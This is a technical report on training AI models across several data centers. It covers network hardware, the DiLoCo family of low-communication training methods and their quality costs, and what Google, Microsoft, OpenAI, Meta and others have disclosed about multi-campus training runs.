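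Ordinary data center switches have too little memory for long links. When a receiver signals a sender to slow down, data already on its way keeps arriving for a full round trip. At 400 gigabits per second and 5 ms each way, Scazzariello and colleagues estimate that a switch needs about 500 megabytes of memory for each queue of traffic to avoid losing any of that data. Manufacturers therefore sell deep-buffer switches for the edge of a site. Haim's *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* describes the ones WhiteFiber uses, which hold bursts in high-bandwidth memory and spread traffic evenly over the available fibers. Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS uses software algorithms that, according to CRN's *Nvidia*, adjust the network to the distance between data centers.

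Capacity is rising too. Epoch's design uses about 240 switches per site, each handling 51.2 terabits per second. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents a Meta switch with twice that capacity, which would halve the number needed. For longer routes, the chip company Marvell planned to send customers samples of new optical interconnects in late 2026 (Shilov, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, 2026).

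## How well does training work when sites communicate only rarely?

Synchronous training over dedicated fiber needs links of petabits per second because every campus sends a full gradient after every batch. Researchers at Google have developed an alternative in which each site trains alone for tens or hundreds of batches between exchanges, so the links need far less capacity. But this changes the computation from what a single large site would do, and the finished model may be worse. Making up for that with extra computing could cost a developer more than the fiber would have.

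### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, whose parameters are *θ*<sub>old</sub>.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* batches, using an ordinary training algorithm and sending nothing to the other sites.
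3. Each site *m* subtracts its new parameters, *θ<sub>m</sub>*, from the old ones. The *M* sites average these differences: *Δ* = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ*<sub>old</sub> − *θ<sub>m</sub>*).
4. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, treats *Δ* as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model: *θ*<sub>new</sub> = OuterOpt(*θ*<sub>old</sub>, *Δ*). Every site starts the next round from *θ*<sub>new</sub>.

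Suppose there are two sites and a single parameter, which starts at 10. After *H* batches, the parameter is 9.0 at one site and 9.4 at the other. The decreases are 1.0 and 0.6, so their average, *Δ*, is 0.8. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts *Δ* from 10 and gets 9.2, the average of the two sites' values.

Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With a typical learning rate of 0.4 and momentum of 0.9, the parameter falls by 0.61 in the first round. If *Δ* is 0.8 again in the second round, the parameter falls by 0.87. When the sites keep moving a parameter in the same direction, the shared copy soon moves farther each round than the sites do on average.

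In the main test, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 batches. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the groups exchanged updates every 1,000 batches than when they did so every 50.

### Sending the model in pieces

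DiLoCo reduces the total data sent between sites but not the peak rate, because every site sends its whole update at once at the end of each round and then waits for the result. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to fix this. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and gave every fragment its own schedule for being exchanged. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the sites might exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They also let the sites continue training while a fragment is in transit, and they compressed the updates to 4 bits per number.

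In a simulation of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, these changes kept the chips computing 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300. The real training runs were smaller, with two copies of the model and at most 4 billion parameters. The outer optimizer needs extra data that would raise memory use by two-thirds. Keeping most of that data in the host computers' ordinary memory cuts the increase on the AI chips to about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

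If the sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design spread each exchange over 100 batches, or eight minutes, the bandwidth they need would fall from 6 petabits per second to about 2.4 terabits per second, even at 16 bits per number. WhiteFiber's commercial link carries more than 50 times that.

Training during an exchange is risky because the update that arrives is based on a model several steps old. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes two attempts to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way without dividing it into fragments. Both runs diverged (their error rose sharply instead of falling), one after about 900 steps and the other after about 500. Dividing the model into fragments therefore seems necessary for stability as well as for saving bandwidth.

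### Training without waiting for every site

Under Streaming DiLoCo, the sites must still keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends its progress to a central program called the syncer. The syncer holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors.

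When a fragment is due for an exchange, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners have reported. It combines their versions of the fragment, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. It leaves out any learner that is late or broken. A learner that has been down for a long time copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

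The syncer can be set to wait for a minimum of only one learner, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) shows that this can make the model worse. In one test, eight learners used two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, goodput (the share of machine time spent on useful training) was 84%. With a minimum of one, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer was often processing one learner's work at a time. Adding a short grace period, in which the syncer used spare time to wait for more learners, raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%. This matters for linked campuses because those built in different years will usually have different chips.

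Another difficulty is that updates from different learners are almost perpendicular to one another, so the average of eight updates is only about a third as long as each one. Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the combined update at full length. This improved results greatly with 16 learners but made no consistent difference with eight.

### Which results are simulated

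The *Decoupled DiLoCo* announcement (Douillard, 2026) combines simulations with real training runs. The table separates them and adds a fairer goodput baseline from the technical paper.

| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulated |
| Goodput at 1.2 million chips, baseline without elastic recovery | 27% | 88% | Simulated |
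| Goodput at 1.2 million chips, baseline with elastic recovery | 58% | 88% | Simulated |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training runs |

With elastic recovery, when a chip fails, the system drops the affected group of chips, pauses to reorganise and continues with the rest. Google's Gemini team described such a method in 2025, so 58% is a better estimate than 27% of what a leading developer would get without Decoupled DiLoCo.

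The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, there is a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. The paper calls this rate aggressive. If chips failed once every eight years, the cluster would have about as many failures as 150,000 chips do at the assumed rate. At that size, goodput is 88% with elastic recovery and 98% with Decoupled DiLoCo, so Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10.

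A developer could get the same protection from failures by dividing a single campus into eight learners, so the goodput results are not a reason to build several sites instead of one. They do mean that a developer that already has several sites can lose one without having to stop the run.

A network of sites can also use spare capacity better. In one experiment, a run with four permanent learners borrowed up to 12 more for half of its computing and finished in 62% of the time it would have taken without them. Data parallelism with the same borrowed chips took 80%.

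Google tested the method over real long distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, training this way was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The comparison favours the new method, because conventional training would hardly work on such links, where sending a 12-billion-parameter gradient at 16 bits per number takes 38 to 96 seconds. A company with its own fiber would not face that delay. The announcement gives no benchmark score for the model, so the run is stronger evidence that the system works than that it preserves quality.

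### What splitting costs in quality

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence on quality in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes with data parallelism and with DiLoCo, tuning the settings for each. The DiLoCo runs exchanged updates every 30 batches. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) was than data parallelism's. A replica is one separately trained copy of the model, so eight replicas could represent eight sites.

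| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Adding replicas makes the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues fitted formulas to these results and predicted that DiLoCo with two replicas would beat data parallelism above several billion parameters. Test runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

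Even one replica does slightly better than data parallelism. Using one replica saves no communication, so the gain must come from the outer optimizer, which a single campus could use too. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss with eight replicas is 1.1% higher than with data parallelism and about 1.5% higher than with one replica.

Even small differences in loss like these take a lot of computing to make up. In the same experiments, ordinary training of a model with 2.4 billion parameters used about 3.4 times as much computing as training one with 1.3 billion, and its loss was 5.4% lower. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 26% more computing to make up for a loss 1.1% higher. Epoch AI estimates from the same study that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so matching the original result would take 50% more.

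Synchronous training over good fiber is much cheaper than that. In Epoch's design, the network and the waiting together add roughly 6% to the cost of the buildings and chips. For a developer that can get the fiber, DiLoCo would save money only if it needed less than about 6% more computing, which by the same rough conversion means a loss penalty below about 0.3%.

The penalty might become small in larger models. As models grew 70-fold, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, the loss penalty for using eight replicas fell by a factor of 3.5. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 0.2% at a trillion parameters. But this extrapolates across another 400-fold increase in size, and the value of each 0.1% of loss may also change with model size.

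DiLoCo has another possible advantage for very large runs. Epoch's synchronous design relies on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which may be too large to be efficient. Under DiLoCo, each of the 23 sites would take its own training steps on about 48 million tokens, less than the 63 million that DeepSeek-V3 used. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works better with large total batches than data parallelism does. If very large synchronous batches work badly, DiLoCo could be the better choice even for a developer with excellent fiber.

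### Does the damage appear later?

A model can have a good loss after pretraining and still respond badly to the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a severe case in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers, using nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot.

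After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.207 for the standard model. The gap was much wider after training on conversations and fine-tuning, when the standard model scored 0.119 on a combined chat benchmark and the DiLoCo model scored 0.016. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the standard model got 33% and the DiLoCo model got 25%, which is what guessing would give if each question has four options. Switching the DiLoCo model to standard training after pretraining didn't help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations drift apart while they train separately, and that averaging them does lasting damage.

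A poorly tuned pretraining run is at least as plausible an explanation. The DiLoCo model's pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the standard model's. At the same size and with the same number of replicas, Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045. Acker and colleagues exchanged updates every 100 batches rather than every 30 and used a different mix of training algorithms, so settings taken from the earlier study may not have suited their run.

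The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports no such collapse in a larger model. It compares 5-billion-parameter models that were pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and given the same light post-training. On a test of school mathematics, the standard model scored 23.8%, while the DiLoCo models scored 35.4% without simulated hardware failures and 28.7% with them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, the standard model scored 21.4%, while the DiLoCo models scored 18.6% without failures and 18.3% with them. On coding and multilingual tests, the models scored within about a point of each other.

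The two DiLoCo models' mathematics scores differ by nearly seven points, which suggests that single scores in this experiment are noisy. The lower MMLU-Pro scores may also be noise, but both DiLoCo models fell short by about three points, so the shortfall is worth checking in larger runs. Leading developers now put much more computing into post-training than this light recipe did, and a weakness that is hard to see here might matter more after long reinforcement learning.

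### Training over the ordinary internet

Projects that pool computers over the internet have the most to gain from these methods. INTELLECT-1, which *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes as a tenfold increase on its developers' earlier work, used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 batches. Epoch AI reports that its contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 7 minutes, or about 16% of the time. Epoch estimates that the finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computing to train. This suggests that training over the internet did not reduce the model's quality much.

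Later projects have used larger models. Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model over its Templar network at the end of 2025, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) covered a distributed run of the same size the following March. Templar was delivering about a 300th of the useful computing that Epoch expected from a leading data center at the time.

Parameter counts can give a misleading idea of progress. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a method that its developers tested on a 107-billion-parameter model. They trained the model only partially, on machines whose connections they had artificially slowed to 1 gigabit per second. They reported a 357-fold speedup, but the baseline was ordinary data parallelism on the same slow connections.

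Clusters on different continents could also train one model this way. A signal takes at least 75 ms to cover 15,000 km of fiber. Waiting that long after every batch could slow a run noticeably, but the delay hardly matters if the clusters exchange updates every few dozen batches and keep training in the meantime. Distance is therefore less of a problem than showing that a much larger model loses little quality when trained this way.

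### The gap to frontier models

Google's 5-billion-parameter comparison used about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per model. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or 100,000 times as many. The largest model that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares directly with standard training has 9 billion parameters. The paper also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but the largest of these used 3.8 billion per token. Decoupled DiLoCo matched standard training in all these comparisons, and nothing so far suggests that it performs worse as models grow, but the comparisons cover only a narrow range of relatively small models.

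The clearest test would be to train the same large model twice on the same data, once synchronously and once split among eight learners, with well-tuned settings and full post-training for both. Runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still be hundreds of times smaller than a run on a gigawatt site, but they would close more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A cheaper test would train pairs of smaller models at several sizes and use the results to predict the penalty at the largest size before training at that size, as Charles and colleagues did for their 10-billion-parameter model. It would also be strong evidence if a leading developer chose the method to pretrain its best model, because a hidden loss of quality would cost the developer far more than the fiber.

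## What have developers trained or announced across several campuses?

Google has pretrained some of its best models across several data centers, using ordinary synchronous training rather than DiLoCo. Microsoft has linked two very large campuses but has not named a model it trained on both. Most other developers have either trained at one site or announced what their equipment should be able to do.

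The table sorts these claims by the strength of their evidence. A released model is the best evidence, because its developer trusted the method with a product that outsiders can test. A working link between campuses is weaker evidence, because its owner may use it to move data, serve users or run smaller jobs. An announced capability may never have been tried at full size.

| Grade | Developer | What the claim covers |
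|---|---|---|
| Released model | Google | Gemini Ultra, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 |
| Released model, distance between clusters undisclosed | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 |
| Working link, no disclosed frontier run | Microsoft | Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin |
| Working link, no disclosed frontier run | Meta | Links between data center regions |
| Working link, no disclosed frontier run | WhiteFiber | Two data centers 83 km apart |
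| Announced capability | Google | Clusters of over a million chips across several sites |

The table leaves out Meta's Prometheus and SpaceX's Colossus 2, because Epoch AI counts each as a single site.

### Google's Gemini runs

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it had trained in multiple data centers on a large fleet of TPUs, its own AI chips (Gemini Team, 2023, *Gemini*). Google had trained its earlier flagship, PaLM 2, at a single facility, according to the trade publication DCD.

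These chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. Google split the model among the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, much as Epoch AI's 10 GW design does between sites. The Gemini Team found that Google's existing network was fast enough for synchronous training, and Google's software ran data exchanges at the same time as computation as much as possible.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but he wouldn't say how many. His reasons for spreading it out were that the other sites could carry on if one had power trouble, and that Google could assemble a larger cluster than the space and power at one site would allow. So by 2023, Google was already using a network to get around the limits of a single site.

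The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives more detail about a later run, in which Google again used synchronous data parallelism, this time over several 8,960-chip pods of newer TPUs in multiple data centers. One program coordinated all the chips through Pathways, Google's system for running a single job on many groups of chips. With elastic recovery, each hardware failure delayed training by tens of seconds, and the run then continued at about 97% of full speed. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

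Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to regrouping after failures and half to rare cases in which regrouping didn't work. Google also repeated or discarded about 4.5% of the steps while debugging the model, so roughly 89% of the time went into steps that advanced the training. For Gemini Ultra, the equivalent figure rose from 85% to 97% when Google began recovering from failures with spare copies of the model kept in the machines' memory instead of reloading it from storage.

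These percentages show that Google could keep a run going across several data centers, but they give little indication of how much the distance slowed it. If long links had made every step 5% slower, goodput could have stayed the same, because slow steps still count as useful time. To measure the slowdown, Google would have to compare the speed of the same run in one place and in several, as Nvidia did between Chicago and Ashburn.

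### How far apart were the data centers?

Neither Gemini report says how far apart the sites were. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe two groups of Google campuses, one around Columbus, Ohio, and the other around Omaha, Nebraska. Three campuses in the Omaha group are about 15 miles (24 km) apart, and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles (80 km) away. They say Google's software could split a synchronous run among campuses in one such region. At these distances, light travels between campuses in less than half a millisecond.

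Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that Google had trained Gemini 1.5 in "multiple metro areas" over connections with high bandwidth but "pretty long latency". He added that Google did the same for its largest runs and could keep them fully synchronous. His description of the latency suggests that Google had also joined campuses much farther apart than Omaha and Lincoln, since an engineer would hardly call the delay of under half a millisecond between them "pretty long". The phrase "multiple metro areas" alone doesn't establish a long distance, because Omaha and Lincoln are themselves separate metropolitan areas.

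Dean gave 50 ms as an example of a delay that wouldn't matter much, not as a measurement from a Gemini run. His reason was that one training step of a large model usually takes at least a few seconds. If he meant a round trip, a signal could travel 5,000 km through fiber and back in that time, which is far enough to cross the United States.

Patel and colleagues had been more pessimistic. They put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 ms and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Dean's reasoning is more convincing for runs that exchange gradients once per step. If a step takes three seconds, waiting 43 ms adds 1.4%, even if the chips sit idle. Noam Shazeer, who was on the podcast with Dean, said the real requirement is enough bandwidth for the sites to exchange their gradients within the time of one step.

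Patel and colleagues also expected the industry to move back to asynchronous training, in which sites don't wait for one another, but Google had not done so for Gemini 2.5. Shazeer preferred synchronous runs because researchers can repeat them and compare the results. Dean noted that Pathways supports asynchronous updates, though Google wasn't using them for Gemini, and he thought larger runs might create pressure to do so. Decoupled DiLoCo moves toward asynchronous training, but the model Google trained with it across four US regions had only 12 billion parameters.

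### Google's million-chip cluster

Google's 2026 claims are much larger. In April, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) introduced Virgo, a network for Google's eighth-generation training chip, the TPU 8t, in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*. They write that Virgo can connect 134,000 of these chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. For Nvidia's newest chips, they give limits of 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across sites.

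Chip counts can mislead, so it helps to convert them. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the chip's peak speed as 12.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, which runs at twice the speed of the next format up. If that format is 8-bit, each chip is worth about 3.2 H100-equivalents:

(12.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 2) ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.2

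On this estimate, the 134,000 chips in one data center would provide about 430,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Colossus 2 had in October 2026. A million chips would provide 3.2 million, more than twice as much as Colossus 2. Google would need eight data centers to reach a million chips if it filled them to Virgo's limit, and some of the eight could be on the same campus.

Google has announced this capability, but Vahdat and Lohmeyer describe only what it "can connect" and report no completed run. Google's cloud customers could not yet use the TPU 8t when they wrote. Gupta and Mugazambi put the bandwidth inside one data center at up to 47 petabits per second, but neither article gives the bandwidth between training sites, which would determine how quickly a million chips could exchange gradients.

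The articles also don't explain how Google trains its current models. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that the same infrastructure powers Google's flagship Gemini models, but they don't connect the million-chip cluster to Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. Google's motive has not changed since 2023. In a later article, *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, Koley and Singh (2026) write that Google spreads AI work across campuses because demand often exceeds the space and power of individual facilities. They point out that moving data over fiber is easier than moving electricity. Traffic on Google's long-distance network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, though that includes traffic from everything else Google does.

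### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Fairwater is Microsoft's design for very large AI campuses. Microsoft opened one near Atlanta in October 2025 and announced the next month that it had connected the site to the first Fairwater campus, in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Light takes at least 5.6 ms to cover that distance in fiber, and longer if the cable route is indirect.

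Inside each campus, Microsoft packs the chips as tightly as it can. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs in a building whose two-story layout shortens the cables between racks. Every GPU on the campus belongs to one network with only two levels of switches. Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on supercomputers, calculates how large such a network can be. A standard switch has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second. If Microsoft splits each port into eight slower ones, the switch has 512. Each lower-level switch can then connect 256 GPUs and use its other 256 ports to reach the upper level. With 512 lower-level switches, the network can hold 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs without a bottleneck.

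Microsoft built the AI WAN, a dedicated wide-area network of fiber-optic cables, to connect campuses. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives its length as 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier. That number doesn't show how much data can pass between the Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses. Telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft does the same, a single 144-strand cable between them would account for about 100,000 miles.

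Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, gave a more useful figure in a talk. Lockwood quotes him as putting the AI WAN's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second in 2025. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 80 ms to cross a link of that speed, which is short compared with a training step of several seconds. But Microsoft describes Fairwater as a design for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. A gradient with 100 trillion numbers would take 4 seconds, almost as long as the whole step in Epoch's 10 GW design. For such a model, Microsoft would need faster links, fewer bits per number or less frequent exchanges. Guthrie's figure may also be out of date, and he may have meant the whole network rather than a single route.

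Microsoft names OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants as users of the network, but it has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained on both campuses. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, spoke in the present tense of "a network of sites supporting that one job". However, Epoch AI found no AI computing capacity operating at the Wisconsin campus in late January 2026, more than two months after the announcement. By mid-April it estimated 450,000 H100-equivalents there. If these estimates are right, a large run across both Fairwater campuses could not have started before early 2026. Microsoft could have linked Atlanta to older sites before then, because the AI WAN also connects to its earlier supercomputers.

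Frontier developers have probably used at least one Fairwater campus for training. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026) describes MRC, a network protocol that spreads data over many paths and routes it around failures. OpenAI and Microsoft run MRC in their largest training clusters and have used it to train their latest frontier models. According to Lockwood, Fairwater uses it too. But the paper describes the network inside a cluster, so it doesn't show whether any of those models was trained across two campuses.

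Even a statement that a model was "trained across Fairwater" could mean several things. Microsoft lists pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the network's uses, and it can assign different jobs to different sites. One campus could generate attempts for reinforcement learning while another updated the model. That would count as multi-campus training, but it could run over a much slower link than synchronous pretraining needs.

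Microsoft says it built the second site so far from the first because of the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud service, spoke of the need to train across regions and claimed that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because no one else had reached Microsoft's scale. His claim is hard to accept, since Google's Kurian had given space and power as a reason for spreading out Gemini Ultra's training almost two years earlier.

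### OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon

OpenAI has confirmed that it used "multicluster" training for GPT-4.5, Lockwood reports. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models that developers trained across multiple clusters. But a single campus can hold several clusters, as each site did in Kurian's description of Gemini Ultra. Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper on power use, according to which large synchronous jobs may fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but those datacenters could be next door to each other or hundreds of kilometres apart. OpenAI may therefore have trained GPT-4.5, a released model, across several campuses, but the evidence is weaker than for Gemini.

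Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to link very large campuses and train AI across the whole country. They expected the two companies to be the first with a computing system of several gigawatts. By July 2026, the Atlanta campus had 636 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and the Wisconsin campus had 369 MW. The two total about 1 GW, so the plan, if it is still in place, is behind those expectations.

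OpenAI's other sites may be harder to join because they have different owners. Epoch AI lists eight campuses in the Stargate project, which Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 are building or running for OpenAI. Linking them to Fairwater would mean connecting the networks of competing cloud companies. That is possible, but Microsoft could build the AI WAN without asking other companies to change their equipment.

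Anthropic is in a similar position. It uses three Amazon campuses, at New Carlisle in Indiana and at Madison and Ridgeland in Mississippi, which together had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. It also uses SpaceX's Colossus 1, part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 and a smaller site in New York State that belongs to Fluidstack. Amazon's campuses run on chips that Amazon designed, while the SpaceX sites use Nvidia chips. Mixing the two kinds of chip in one synchronous run would be awkward, but there is no obstacle that fundamental to joining the three Amazon campuses.

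Patel and colleagues named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers already carrying out plans to train on several campuses. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon seems to have confirmed such a run. A reported plan from 2024 is not enough evidence to include either company in the table, even though Anthropic has as much reason as any developer to link its sites.

### Meta and SpaceX

Meta trained Muse Wonder, the frontier model it released in October 2026, at a single location, the first phase of Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of more than 85% in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Interruptions came about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, so a run on 100,000 GPUs would have stopped about every 28 minutes. Fixes to the chips' built-in software have since raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

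Meta's Prometheus is a single site, but its engineers face some of the problems of a linked network. They have to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings over miles of fiber and make them work as one machine. Meta plans to expand the site to about a million GPUs "functioning in lockstep", roughly the number of chips that Google promises across several sites.

Google's figure for Gemini 2.5, about 89% after subtracting the repeated steps, is slightly higher than the minimum Meta gives for pretraining. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different chips and probably counted lost time differently. Still, they suggest that a run on one site can lose as much time to frequent hardware failures as a run on several.

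Meta could also train across regions. Its links between data center regions have 40 to 120 times the capacity that Guthrie gave for Microsoft's AI WAN. The gradient of a 100-trillion-parameter model would cross the slowest of them in 0.1 seconds. Meta has not said that it used these links for Muse Wonder, and Lee and colleagues describe only the Ohio site.

SpaceX has concentrated its computing even more. Its two Colossus sites are both in the Memphis area, and a short fiber route could join them. But Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1. If this is right, SpaceX has rented out the older site instead of adding it to its own training runs. SpaceX does not appear to have described a training run across both sites.

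Linked clusters are no longer limited to the largest companies, and smaller ones can now rent one. Lagonsin reports that WhiteFiber's customers see its two data centers as a single cluster. WhiteFiber's link is partly a way around the limits on power, land and permits that delay new campuses. The link has about a third of the capacity that Guthrie gave for Microsoft's AI WAN.

### Is this still below frontier scale?

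Training across campuses is uncommon, but it has been done at frontier scale. Google is the only developer that has clearly described pretraining released frontier models at several sites, and OpenAI is the only other likely case.

The second half is harder to reconcile with Gemini. Gemini Ultra beat the best published results on 30 of the 32 benchmarks in its report, and Dean was talking about Google's largest runs. These were frontier models when Google trained them, but the largest sites have grown since then. The training data for Gemini 2.5 ends in January 2025, when the largest single site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That site doubled in size the following month. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million in October 2026, about fifteen times the January figure and seven times the February one. A run that filled a leading site in early 2025 would use only a small part of one now.

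Google has not disclosed how many chips it used for Gemini 2.5, but the rate of hardware failures allows a rough estimate. Hardware problems interrupted the run several times an hour. If TPUs caused as many interruptions per chip as Meta's GPUs, two an hour would imply about 94,000 chips, or ten pods. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, because TPUs may be more or less reliable than GPUs, but a run on only two or three pods would probably have been interrupted less often.

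Google has shown that synchronous training across data centers works for a leading model, probably with tens of thousands of chips or more. No developer has publicly shown it with a million H100-equivalents. Hardware failures and batch sizes may be bigger obstacles to reaching that scale than the fiber between campuses, and they also affect training on a single campus.

How linked groups compare with the largest single sites can depend heavily on what a ranking counts. Data Center Richness reports in *Data Centers 2026* (2026) that SemiAnalysis put Google's Omaha and Columbus groups at the top of its list of AI data centers at the start of 2026, because it counted linked campuses as one "AI supercomputer". Epoch AI counts every campus separately, so neither group appears in its list of record holders after 2024.

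The next table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2026. For Fairwater Atlanta, it uses the slightly higher figure that Epoch published in July.

| Group | Sites | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Link between the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all sites with AI capacity in Epoch's data | 14 | 1.8 million | Google trains across data centers, but has not disclosed a run on all of these |
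| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin | 2 | 1.2 million | Dedicated network |
| Amazon, campuses for Anthropic | 3 | 1.2 million | None disclosed |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1 | 1.1 million | Single site |
| Meta, Prometheus | 1 | 0.8 million | Single site |
| Google, Columbus area | 3 | 0.5 million | Fast regional fiber, according to Patel and colleagues |
| Google, Omaha area | 4 | 0.5 million | Fast regional fiber, according to Patel and colleagues |

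The two Fairwater campuses together were about 10% larger than Colossus 2, which is within the error of the estimates. Colossus 2 then grew by a third, while Epoch did not expect Wisconsin's next expansion until February 2027. Microsoft's best-known link between campuses has therefore given it a machine about as large as the largest single site, without having to find a gigawatt of power in one place.

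Google's largest site in mid-2026 had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of what Colossus 2 had, although Google had more total computing capacity than any other group in the table. A developer that could train across campuses and had less need for giant ones would build in roughly this way. But Google also has older reasons to spread out, since it has run search, video and cloud services from many locations for decades. It is also building a campus called Goodnight, which Epoch expects to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027, more than six times as much as Google's largest site had in mid-2026.

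## Why do developers still build very large campuses if training can be split?

Google has trained models across several data centers since 2023, yet it is preparing a Texas campus with about a gigawatt of IT power. Microsoft built a fiber network to link its Fairwater campuses, and one of them, in Wisconsin, is due to become the largest AI site in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the finished Wisconsin campus will cost $85.7 billion. Microsoft would be unlikely to spend that much on one site if it thought linked campuses could replace large ones.

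### What a single campus saves

One campus is easier to run than several. Epoch AI notes that every long-distance link is another part that can fail, and that extra sites complicate the software that schedules work, saves progress and synchronizes the chips. Handling this complexity takes engineers' time but need not waste much computing. In Epoch's 10 GW design, waiting for distant sites lengthens training by no more than about 5%.

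Companies keep pursuing giant data centers even though power for them is so hard to find. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* infers from this that splitting a run must lose substantial efficiency. That doesn't follow, since companies may want giant sites for reasons unrelated to training speed.

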